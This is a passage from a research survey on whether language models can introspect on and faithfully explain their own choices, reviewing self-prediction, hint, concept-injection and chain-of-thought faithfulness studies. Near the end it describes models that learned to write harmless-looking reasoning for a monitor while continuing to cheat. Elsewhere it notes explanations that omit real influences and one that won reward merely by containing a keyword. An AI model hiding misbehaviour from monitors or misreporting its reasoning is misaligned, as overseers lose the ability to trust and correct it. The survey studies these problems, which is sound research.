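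They took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training and never updated them. They also penalised the model for changing its behaviour, but it changed somewhat anyway. For example, the original model might answer A with a hint and B without it, so it is trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If the trained model now answers B either way, an accurate model would predict no change, while one that had merely learned its training text would still predict a change.

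When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. This ability came from the training. Before training, its explanations were correct in only 14 to 18% of cases, even when given a few examples.

Guo and colleagues also compared the changed model with an observer, another copy of the original model trained on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. On the exam questions, the observer explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the changed model did well only because its new behaviour was easier to describe.

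In a further experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour. The correct explanations for the two models agreed in only 53% of cases. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but its explanations still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's. In another experiment, the researchers taught Qwen answers to nonsense science questions, without explanations, while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. Qwen correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to the nonsense questions.

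These are strong results for self-prediction, but they don't show that the model can describe how it decides. The model sees the full question again, so it could work out what it would answer without the hint and report that. Plunkett and colleagues make this point about an earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues (2024), in which models learned to predict their own answers better than other models could. Plunkett's group regards such self-simulation as a very limited kind of introspection, because it gives the model's answer without the reasons behind it.

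Self-simulation would still be useful to someone who wants to know whether a hint mattered. The results also support Mayne and colleagues' suggestion that models predict themselves poorly because training never rewards accurate self-prediction. Guo and colleagues' models improved when training did reward it, although their task was easier than the one in Mayne's study because the researchers had already picked out the text to remove.

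Researchers don't yet understand what conditions the effect depends on. When Guo and colleagues stopped penalising changes in behaviour, the effect reversed, and the explanations matched the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour. They proposed that the effect requires training explanations that stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. In one experiment, it appeared when at least 70% of the explanations matched that behaviour and disappeared at 60%. But when they made the model change faster during training, its behaviour moved further from those explanations and the effect grew, which their account does not predict. The exam-question result also held for four other models, including Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model learned only one task, so it is unknown whether the skill would carry over from, say, hints to refusals.

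### Rewarding models for mentioning an influence

In Guo and colleagues' tasks, the question pointed to the possible influence. Cheah and colleagues tried to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to mention influences unprompted in ordinary explanations. They inserted either a random word or somebody's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C".

The researchers first fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On new questions from the same datasets, the correlation between these yes-or-no answers and the truth rose above 0.5 for both kinds of insertion. But when the same models explained their answers in their own words, they still tended to leave out the influence, and sometimes wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision. So a model can fail to mention an influence that it would identify if asked.

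Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The table shows the phi score before and after this training, which is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

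| Insertion and questions | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, same datasets as in training | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Random words, other datasets | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinions, same datasets as in training | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Opinions, other datasets | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Cheah and colleagues say that the skill generalises well to new datasets, but it did so only for opinions and hardly at all for random words. Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve performance on the other. The best result they highlight is a score of 0.178 for Llama, but their text and results table are inconsistent about whether it came from training on random words or on opinions.

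The models may not have needed self-knowledge to succeed with opinions. The inserted opinion always favoured a wrong answer, and the model could see its own answer when it wrote the explanation. If the teacher favoured C and the model answered C, the teacher probably influenced it. An observer who read the question and the answer could draw the same conclusion. Random words give no such clue, which may be why the models did worse with them. Researchers could test whether self-knowledge is needed by training a second model to explain the first model's answers and checking whether it scores as well.

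Some of the improvement may also come from changes in the models' answers. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential, and they did not update those labels. They warn that the models' answers may have drifted towards the labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more open.

The reward also depended only on whether the explanation contained the inserted word. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model must say what he will want to do next. Llama first answered that he would give them in an organised fashion. When the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized" in that option, Llama instead answered that he would make sure the directions were accurate. After training, it explained this answer by saying that Remy would want to be concise and would not worry about whether the directions were accurate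 or "tutorially" organised. This explanation contradicted the answer but earned the full reward because it contained the word.

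## Whether a model's reports draw on its own workings

A model that correctly says it favours cheap flats may be drawing on whatever makes it choose them or on a separately learned fact that happens to match its choices, and the report's accuracy alone cannot show which.

To test whether a model's reports draw on its own workings, researchers have compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with other models' predictions of it, altered models' activations and asked the models about the change, and looked for parts of a model that produce both its choices and its reports.

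### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about replies they had not given. For example, they showed a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its reply would be if it were asked to complete the sentence. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer this question without a chain of thought. The researchers found the true reply by having the model complete the sentence in a separate conversation.

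Models did poorly at first, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new sets of questions.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy about itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

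Each model outperformed the other on questions about itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The models' predictions also changed along with their behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. Guo and colleagues later found a similar effect with explanations.

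Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by working out the reply internally and then picking out its second character. When asked for the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer. Self-simulation would explain why they failed to predict these longer replies, because a model can't compose a whole review internally before it writes its first word.

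Plunkett and colleagues pointed out that even successful self-simulation would not reveal a model's reasons. The test closest to a causal self-report had a negative result. The researchers trained models to predict whether a hint, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 76.5% of the time. Llama had evidently learned something about when it changes its answers, but no more than another model could learn from Llama's behaviour.

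Guo and colleagues did find that a model explained its response to hints better than an observer did. Their models had to give the answer they would have reached without the hint, whereas Binder's only had to indicate whether their answer would change. Simulating itself may help a model more with Guo's task, because the simulation produces a specific answer.

### Comparing a model with its near twins

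GPT-4o may have failed to predict Llama because the two models differ in their training data and design, and a model more similar to Llama might have done better. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with closely related ones, including models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

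One study tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them for the task. In one experiment, it used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It compared the probability a model gave to each sentence, which shows directly which one the model favours, with the model's answer when asked which was better English. If a model can introspect on its probabilities, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

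The models mostly gave correct answers, but how strongly they preferred one option in their answers was only weakly correlated with how strongly they preferred it in their probabilities, with no correlation above 0.25. Each model's answers also fitted the probabilities of similar models about as well as its own. Song and colleagues got the same result when models chose which of two words better continued a text, including nonsense texts for which there was no correct answer to learn.

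If two models give almost the same probabilities, one that could read its own perfectly would also describe the other's almost perfectly, so equal accuracy on both is little evidence about whether it can read its own. Comparisons between less similar models are more informative. In those too, models showed no special knowledge of themselves once the researchers had accounted for how similar the models were.

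These findings contradict Binder's less directly than they seem to, because Binder's models also did badly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may give models a new ability or bring out one they rarely use. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that other models, such as larger commercial ones, might succeed.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. The paper rejects the "lightweight" definition in Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires only that a report give insight into the model's workings and be based on the model's internal activity at the time.

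One test case is temperature, a setting that controls how often the program running a model picks less likely words. A model can write a paragraph, notice that the writing is wild, and correctly infer that its temperature is high. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model that sees the same prompt and paragraph can infer the temperature just as well. The first model's report is accurate, and the temperature helped cause it, but the model has no privileged access to its temperature.

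This example makes the definition clear but is a poor test of what models can introspect on. The program applies the temperature after the model has calculated its probabilities, so the model can learn the setting only from the resulting words. A preference for cheap flats, by contrast, exists inside the model.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey tested whether a model could report a change to its internal state. To find a pattern of activations for bread, he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that experimenters might inject thoughts into it, added the bread pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

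Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise it might have written "bread" without noticing anything, then inferred from its own reply that the concept had been injected.

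The model failed on most trials. In one, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could take over its replies altogether. When the model succeeded, it often described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up those details.

Explaining a choice takes more than noticing a planted concept, and another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can do this. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But when they also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before that word, Claude could accept the word as intentional.

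The text was the same both times, so the model's report about its intention must have depended on its earlier activations. This is good evidence that the report drew on the model's own workings, but the report was also wrong, because the researchers had written the word. A person who remembers wanting bread might make the same mistake.

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* reported these results in October 2025, so they don't cover Claude models released in 2026. Most follow-up studies have used open models because outside researchers can inspect and alter those models' activations.

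### What models detect

Injecting a pattern into a model's activations might simply make it more likely to answer "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Godet in which injections pushed Mistral-22B towards "yes" about as much when it was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about the injection. But Lindsey found no such effect in Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions, and Godet found that Mistral still detected injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

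In 2025, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raised a broader concern, which they call causal bypassing. An intervention might produce an accurate report without involving the state being reported. For example, if researchers inject the pattern for bread and ask a model what it is thinking about, the pattern may directly push it to write "bread". Morris and Plunkett think it is a better test to ask the model whether it detects an injection than to ask it to name the injected concept, because the pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

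Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma3-27B, an open Google model, detects injections. By default, certain patterns in its activations push it to answer "No". An injected concept activates many other patterns, which together suppress these "No" patterns. When the researchers restored a group of the "No" patterns to their usual levels during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

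Researchers also took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their two patterns, then the exact opposite of that difference. The model detected both injections in 23% of pairs. If it were only responding to a push in one direction, such as towards "yes", it should have detected at most one of them.

The model has a real mechanism for detecting injected concepts, but it may be a fairly general one that detects only that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could tell that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete things. Macar and colleagues likewise found that detecting a concept and naming it relied on largely separate mechanisms.

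A model might therefore be right that something influenced it but still be guessing at what it was. Someone who asks why a loan application failed wants to know which factor counted against it, so knowing only that something influenced the decision would be of little use.

A model's denial is also weak evidence that it has nothing to report. Gemma is trained to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also teaches it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern of activations behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also cite a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection works.

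Training can improve detection further. Macar and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned by Rivera and Africa detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms, although those concepts were not used in training. But detecting an artificial disturbance may not help a model report a state that arose on its own.

There is some evidence that a model's ability to report artificial changes is related to its ability to report signals that arise naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that some of the same parts of the model contributed to both, though the overlap was only moderate. Its results do not settle whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning. The paper suggests testing this by training a separate model to predict the first one's responses, as in Binder's comparison.

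### Looking for a shared mechanism

Atkinson and colleagues examined whether the same parts of a model produce its choices and its reports. They compared an early and a late version of Qwen3-32B from the same training run. Both chose largely according to the characters' tastes, but only the late version reported its weights accurately.

Language models process text in a series of stages called layers, and this one has 64. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added at each layer, and left the original model unchanged. They then switched off the adapter a few layers at a time and found that the late version relied on layers five or six places earlier than the early version did. They suggest that the model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available before the layers that produce descriptions.

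To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that normally failed to report its preferences accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers did not help. This is stronger evidence than the difference between the two versions of the larger model, because here the researchers controlled where the model could store what it learned.

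The researchers then used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the adapter contributes to what the model writes. They increased the adapter's effect from zero to full strength in seven steps. At each step, they calculated how much a slight change in each part's output would affect the model's answer, and they used these results to score each part.

They scored the parts once for choosing and once for reporting, then compared the two lists using cosine similarity. This equals 1 when the scores have the same proportions and 0 when the lists have nothing in common. Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing. If their scores for reporting are 2, 2 and 0, the similarity is:

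(3 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 0) / √((3² + 1² + 0²) × (2² + 2² + 0²)) = 8 / √80 ≈ 0.89

If the scores for reporting are instead 0, 1 and 3, the similarity is only 1/10 = 0.10, because the part that matters most for choosing has no role in reporting.

The researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, adding one of each pair to the early version of the model and the other to the late version. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's tastes from the same examples. All 64 resulting models chose well, but only those based on the late version reported accurately. Their average similarity was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the models that reported inaccurately.

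In the accurate reporters, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 for both choosing and reporting. In the inaccurate ones, it mattered most at layer 38 for reporting but at layer 49 for choosing.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also switched off all but the parts of each adapter that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed about a tenth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

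### What shared parts can prove

Atkinson and colleagues can distinguish groups of models this way, but not individual models, because the two groups' scores overlap. If a model reports accurately but scores low, its reports might be confabulations that happen to be correct, or the method might have missed what its choices and reports share.

Every accurate reporter used the late version of the model and every inaccurate one used the early version, so some other effect of the extra training could have raised the similarity. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by comparing 100 characters within the early version. The model reported more accurately on characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

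The setting was also simple. Each character's tastes consisted of five weights that the researchers chose, so they could check the reports. When they repeated part of the work with Gemma-4, an accurate reporter again relied on earlier layers, but they ran the attribution test only on Qwen models. They don't know whether the method would work for a messier decision, such as whether to hire someone.

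If a stored dislike of large flats shaped both Macbeth's choices and the model's report, Atkinson and colleagues would still count an accurate report as introspection. It might not meet the stricter standard of Song, Lederman and colleagues, because an outsider could learn about the dislike with little effort. Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's weights from only 16 choices, but averaged 24 of the model's reports. A grounded report would be more useful for behaviour that is rare or hard to observe.

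### Reports that change with the wording

A report that tracks how a task is going should stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had to submit data to a program that rejected every submission for a new reason. The model also rated its state with every action, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

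The models could use a tool described as a way to clear "processing strain" and start fresh. It only returned a message that the system was back to normal. In other runs, models had a tool that just checked the system's status.

| Model | Change in rating after the "relief" tool | Change after the status tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
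| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after models used the relief tool, although no model succeeded in any of the 200 runs, including follow-up tests. The status tool matters as a comparison because models might use any tool when their ratings are unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The promise of relief was enough by itself to lower ratings, which still fell by 1.29 points on average when Szeider kept the relief tool's description but made its message neutral.

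These results don't prove that the reports were ungrounded. Although the task stayed the same, reading about relief may have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. Szeider compares this with a patient who takes a sugar pill and truthfully reports less pain.

That defence is weaker for a version in which Szeider told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to ignore any talk of strain. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after they used the relief tool, although the models had made no progress. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable result.

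Szeider asked about strain, but researchers could adapt the test to reports of why a model chose something. They could tell a model, falsely, that a recent update had made it care more about price, then ask it in separate conversations to choose flats and to report how much weight it gives each factor. If its reported weight for price rose but its choices stayed the same, the report would reflect the wording of the false statement. If its choices also shifted towards cheaper flats, the statement might have changed the model's preference, and the report could still draw on the model's own workings.

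## How far the human findings apply to language models

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour using general beliefs about what makes people act. Language models learn to explain things from text that people wrote, including many explanations of why people acted as they did. Models have therefore plausibly learned the same beliefs, and make the same mistakes when they apply them to themselves.

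In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's chain of thought to the reasons a shopper lists for buying a product when something in her surroundings influenced her choice. But they don't claim that models think like people, and they base their main case on experiments with models. That is sensible, because the argument from analogy works only if people's explanations come from causal theories, models' explanations come from people's, and a model has no better basis for its explanations.

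The claim that people explain their own behaviour from common beliefs about behaviour holds only for some questions. People who chose between homes reported how much weight they gave each attribute more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices. So even if models were exactly like people in this respect, their explanations would still be right wherever common beliefs about behaviour are right.

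### Explanations borrowed from people

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Gemini listed six steps, including brainstorming, picturing elephants on the savanna, and revision, during which it said it had read the poem aloud several times. It had no way of doing that, but a human poet might well have done so, and Comsa and Shanahan conclude that Gemini was mimicking human self-reports. They allow that some of the other steps could loosely describe real processes. For example, the rhymes in the first lines do influence the later ones, because the model writes each word based on the text so far. But anyone could describe the rhymes from reading the poem, without knowing how it was written.

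An explanation learned from others is more likely to be wrong when a model uses it to describe itself than when a person does. Someone who learned at school to carry the 1 probably does add that way, so her explanation is likely to be right. Claude gave the same explanation of its own addition, and it was false. If the analogy is right, models should explain their behaviour less accurately than people do wherever they work differently from us.

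The hint tests fit the analogy less well. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers overlooked the position of the stockings, which hardly anyone would consider a reason to prefer a pair. But most people believe that a professor's opinion can sway an exam answer, so a model that applied human theories of influence should mention the professor, and models often don't. They may instead be imitating how people write exam answers, arguing from the subject matter without mentioning who suggested the answer.

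Human text can't be the only source of models' self-reports either. GPT-4o learned tastes from examples of choices, such as Macbeth's preference for small flats, and then reported them, although nobody had ever written about them. Comsa and Shanahan chose temperature as their other test case partly because people have no such setting and so have written no reports of their own for a model to copy. Told that it had a temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly judged from the restraint of its own replies that the temperature was low. When the temperature was high, the model denied having a temperature.

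Researchers could test the analogy more directly by giving a model the file on the applicant for a job at a crisis centre, with and without the spilled coffee, and measuring how much the coffee changed its ratings. They could then ask the model how much the coffee had mattered and ask people to guess. If the model's reports were closer to people's guesses than to the measured effect, it would probably be relying on human theories. If its reports matched the measured effect even where that effect would surprise people, they would have some other source.

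### What a model has to go on

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a language model cannot report how it reached an answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model produces more text by the same word-by-word process. Sarkar says it has no information about the activations or weights involved, which it would need to describe how it reached the answer. He calls the results "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. He thinks this is true even when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single message. Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat the argument but conclude only that real introspection is unlikely.

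Sarkar is right that nothing guarantees a link between a language model's reports about its behaviour and the causes of that behaviour, and that users should not assume one. But there is evidence that the two can be linked. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that altering Claude's activations before the word "bread" changed whether it later said it had meant to write that word. A preference stored in a model's weights can also shape both a choice and a report, even in separate conversations. Whether a link exists should therefore be tested case by case.

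In one of his examples, lawyers in New York asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it replied that they were. This shows the danger of trusting a confident reply, but it is a different problem from inaccurate self-explanation, because the lawyers asked whether the cases existed, not why ChatGPT had produced them.

Barez and colleagues also compare language models to patients whose brain hemispheres can no longer communicate normally. In these patients, the hemisphere that controls speech will explain an action that the other one started, although it has no access to the cause. Barez and colleagues call the comparison speculative. It is also misleading in one respect, because surgeons have cut the connection between these patients' hemispheres, and a language model has no such cut between the parts that answer and the parts that explain.

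Barez and colleagues put more weight on the fact that models compute in parallel. Asked to divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise it from the eight times table and calculate it, all at once, while its text describes only one method. That would explain why a chain of thought is incomplete, but not why it would leave out the factor that mattered most. The brain also works in parallel, as they point out, and people can still say that size mattered more to them than the kitchen when choosing a home. By their own definition, a faithful explanation has to give the causally important factors and how these relate, but can leave out the rest of the computation.

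### Comparing the two attribute-weight studies

Plunkett and colleagues gave models a task much like the one Morris and colleagues gave people, but they tested no people themselves, and the two experiments differ in almost everything that affects the score. *Self-Interpretability* still compares the results and suggests that models can be about as accurate as people. It puts the highest correlation anyone has found between people's reported and actual weights at about 0.80, similar to the 0.74 and 0.75 of its trained models, but the second study of homes by Morris and colleagues reached 0.86.

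| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Their own | Random ones, learned for invented characters |
| Attributes per choice | 9 | 5 |
| Reports | One, after making the choices | Average of ten, in separate conversations from the choices |
| Form of report | Importance and direction asked separately | One number from −100 to 100 |
| Correlation | Calculated for each person, then averaged | Calculated once across 100 characters |
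| Comparison | An observer who saw all the choices | The original model, which saw none |

How researchers calculate the correlation can matter more than the reports. In the invented examples below, two people or characters each report three weights.

| | Actual weights | Reported weights | Correlation for each | Correlation for all six weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person uses only the bottom of the scale | 0, 50, 100 and 0, 50, 100 | 0, 50, 100 and 0, 10, 20 | 1 and 1 | 0.69 |
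| Both reports have the strengths in the wrong order | 60, 70, 80 and −60, −70, −80 | 80, 70, 60 and −80, −70, −60 | −1 and −1 | 0.97 |

In the top row, both people describe their priorities perfectly, but the correlation across all six weights is lower because they use the scale differently. In the bottom row, the reports reverse the order of each character's priorities. The correlation across all six weights is still 0.97 because the reports correctly show that one character likes all three attributes and the other dislikes them.

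In the model task, a model can score well by getting only the direction of each preference right. If it knew only whether each character liked or disliked an attribute, and always answered 100 or −100, its reports would correlate with the intended weights at about 0.87. This is because weights drawn evenly from −100 to 100 have an average size of 50 and a standard deviation of 57.7, and 50/57.7 ≈ 0.87. The trained models could therefore have scored 0.74 without knowing much about how strong any preference was. People choosing homes hardly need self-knowledge to say that they prefer less traffic and a better kitchen, so getting the direction right is weaker evidence of self-knowledge in their case.

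The choice of statistic can change the human result considerably. In the first study of homes, the average of the participants' individual correlations was 0.80. Morris and colleagues also analysed all their participants together in a single regression, which gave a standardised coefficient of 0.65 (in the simplest kind of regression, this coefficient equals the correlation). Without the people who relied on one attribute, the average was 0.75 and the coefficient was 0.44. The trained GPT-4o's 0.74 is below both averages and above both coefficients, so someone could make either people or the model look better by choosing which statistic to compare it with.

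Subtracting the score of each study's comparison group doesn't solve the problem. People choosing homes scored 0.17 higher than their observers, while GPT-4o, before any training on reports, scored 0.44 higher than the original model. But the human observers had 100 choices to learn from, while the original model had only the description of the task. A fairer comparison for GPT-4o would be with another model that had read its choices. With only five attributes to weigh, such a model might do very well.

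A shared test would have people and models choose between the same pairs of homes, using whatever preferences they already had. Both would report once, in the same format, and observers would see both sets of choices. The model should report both with and without its earlier choices in the conversation, because people can remember some of their choices, while a model in a new conversation has no access to its own.

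### Chain of thought and thinking aloud

The attribute-weight tasks ask for a report after the choice, but Ericsson and Simon put more trust in what people say while they work. A chain of thought looks like this second kind of report. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the two because the stated steps can feed back into the reasoning in both cases. A chain of thought is also already in ordinary language, so researchers do not have to decode its steps from activations.

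Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud because they expected it to leave the thinking mostly unchanged. In Karpf's experiment, people who thought aloud solved as many problems as people who didn't. Language models, however, often do better when they write out their steps, so a chain of thought is more like long multiplication on paper than like thinking aloud. As METR's argument implies, a chain of thought is good evidence about the steps the model had to write down, but not about the rest of its reasoning.

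Models sometimes don't use their own written working. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake in their working, never corrected it, and still got the right answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm, then uses the correct length, 13 cm, to find the perimeter. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the previous step. A careful reader can spot this inconsistency, but can't tell from consistent working that a model had memorised the answer.

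The words in a chain of thought may not need to mean anything to improve the answer. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could write filler, such as rows of dots. In another study, models trained on random or corrupted steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. The extra text apparently helped by giving the model more computation. These results show that a chain of thought can improve an answer without describing how the model reached it. They don't show that ordinary chains of thought are filler, because these models had unusual training. The nearest human equivalent may be a pause before answering, which can help a person answer without recording their thoughts.

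Thinking aloud also differs from a model's written reasoning in what is rewarded. Ericsson and Simon's participants simply said what came to mind, whereas developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that people read the accompanying text as a report, although nothing in the training justifies this. When a system answers directly and writes its steps afterwards, the text is even less like thinking aloud, because those steps played no part in the answer.

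### Rerunning, inspecting and training

Evidence about an individual model can be better than evidence about an individual person, because researchers can rerun the model with one factor changed. But asking Tower of Hanoi players for their reasons changed how they played, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself can also change its answers. Researchers can check for this by also asking the question without requesting an explanation.

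Removing a factor that influenced a model's answer may not change the answer, because another factor can take its place. Suppose a model correctly reports that it rated a film review as negative because of the word "dull", but the word "overlong" in the same review would have led to the same rating. Removing "dull" would change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model's explanation was false. Removing each word separately and then both together would reveal the second factor. Similarly, when researchers block one route to an answer inside a model, another can take over. Tests that remove a single factor are therefore better at showing that it mattered than at ruling it out.

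Researchers can inspect a model's activations, whereas they cannot legally or ethically examine a person's thoughts at will. Barez and colleagues say that, in practice, the detailed methods are hard to use on large models and the less demanding ones often find only correlations. Most methods examine one word or word fragment at a time, but a step in an argument usually spans many of these.

Of the differences between people and models, training has the most mixed consequences. Models can practise self-reports thousands of times with immediate feedback, which no person can do. But what they learn depends on the feedback, and human raters may favour explanations that sound good over accurate ones. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking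 reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Baker and colleagues also found that chains of thought could expose models that were cheating on their tasks, so careless training on them could remove a useful way to detect cheating.

Rewarding accuracy avoids that incentive, but researchers must know the true cause beforehand. They can reward a model for mentioning an inserted word that changed its answer, but not for correctly explaining a messy decision whose causes nobody has measured, so the model has to generalise from simpler cases. Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues tried to steer models towards faithful reasoning, with only partial success. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that didn't describe the cause.

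### Whether to hold models to a human standard

Barez and colleagues argue that models should be held to a stricter standard than people, even though people also leave out what influenced them. They give three reasons. In important matters, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while people often use a chain of thought without any such check. Training can teach a model to separate what it writes from what it computes, which people do not normally learn to do. Finally, researchers are free to inspect a model.

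The point about training is overstated, since children also soon learn which reasons adults will accept. The point about checking is stronger. Barez and colleagues analysed 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and found that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the model's reasoning, in their method or in an argument about safety. So did 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. The overall figure is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, but the researchers checked the medical papers further.

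Sarkar observes that human explanations rarely describe what happened in the brain, yet still serve most everyday purposes. He would let models keep producing justifications, with a warning that these do not explain the model's behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to assess. In medicine, the model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. But they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with valuing an explanation as an argument regardless of how it was produced.

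Both can be right because they concern different uses of a model's explanation. If a model cites a blood test to justify a diagnosis, the doctor can look up the result and judge whether it supports the diagnosis, even if she doesn't know whether it influenced the model. But she cannot look up whether the patient's race influenced the model.
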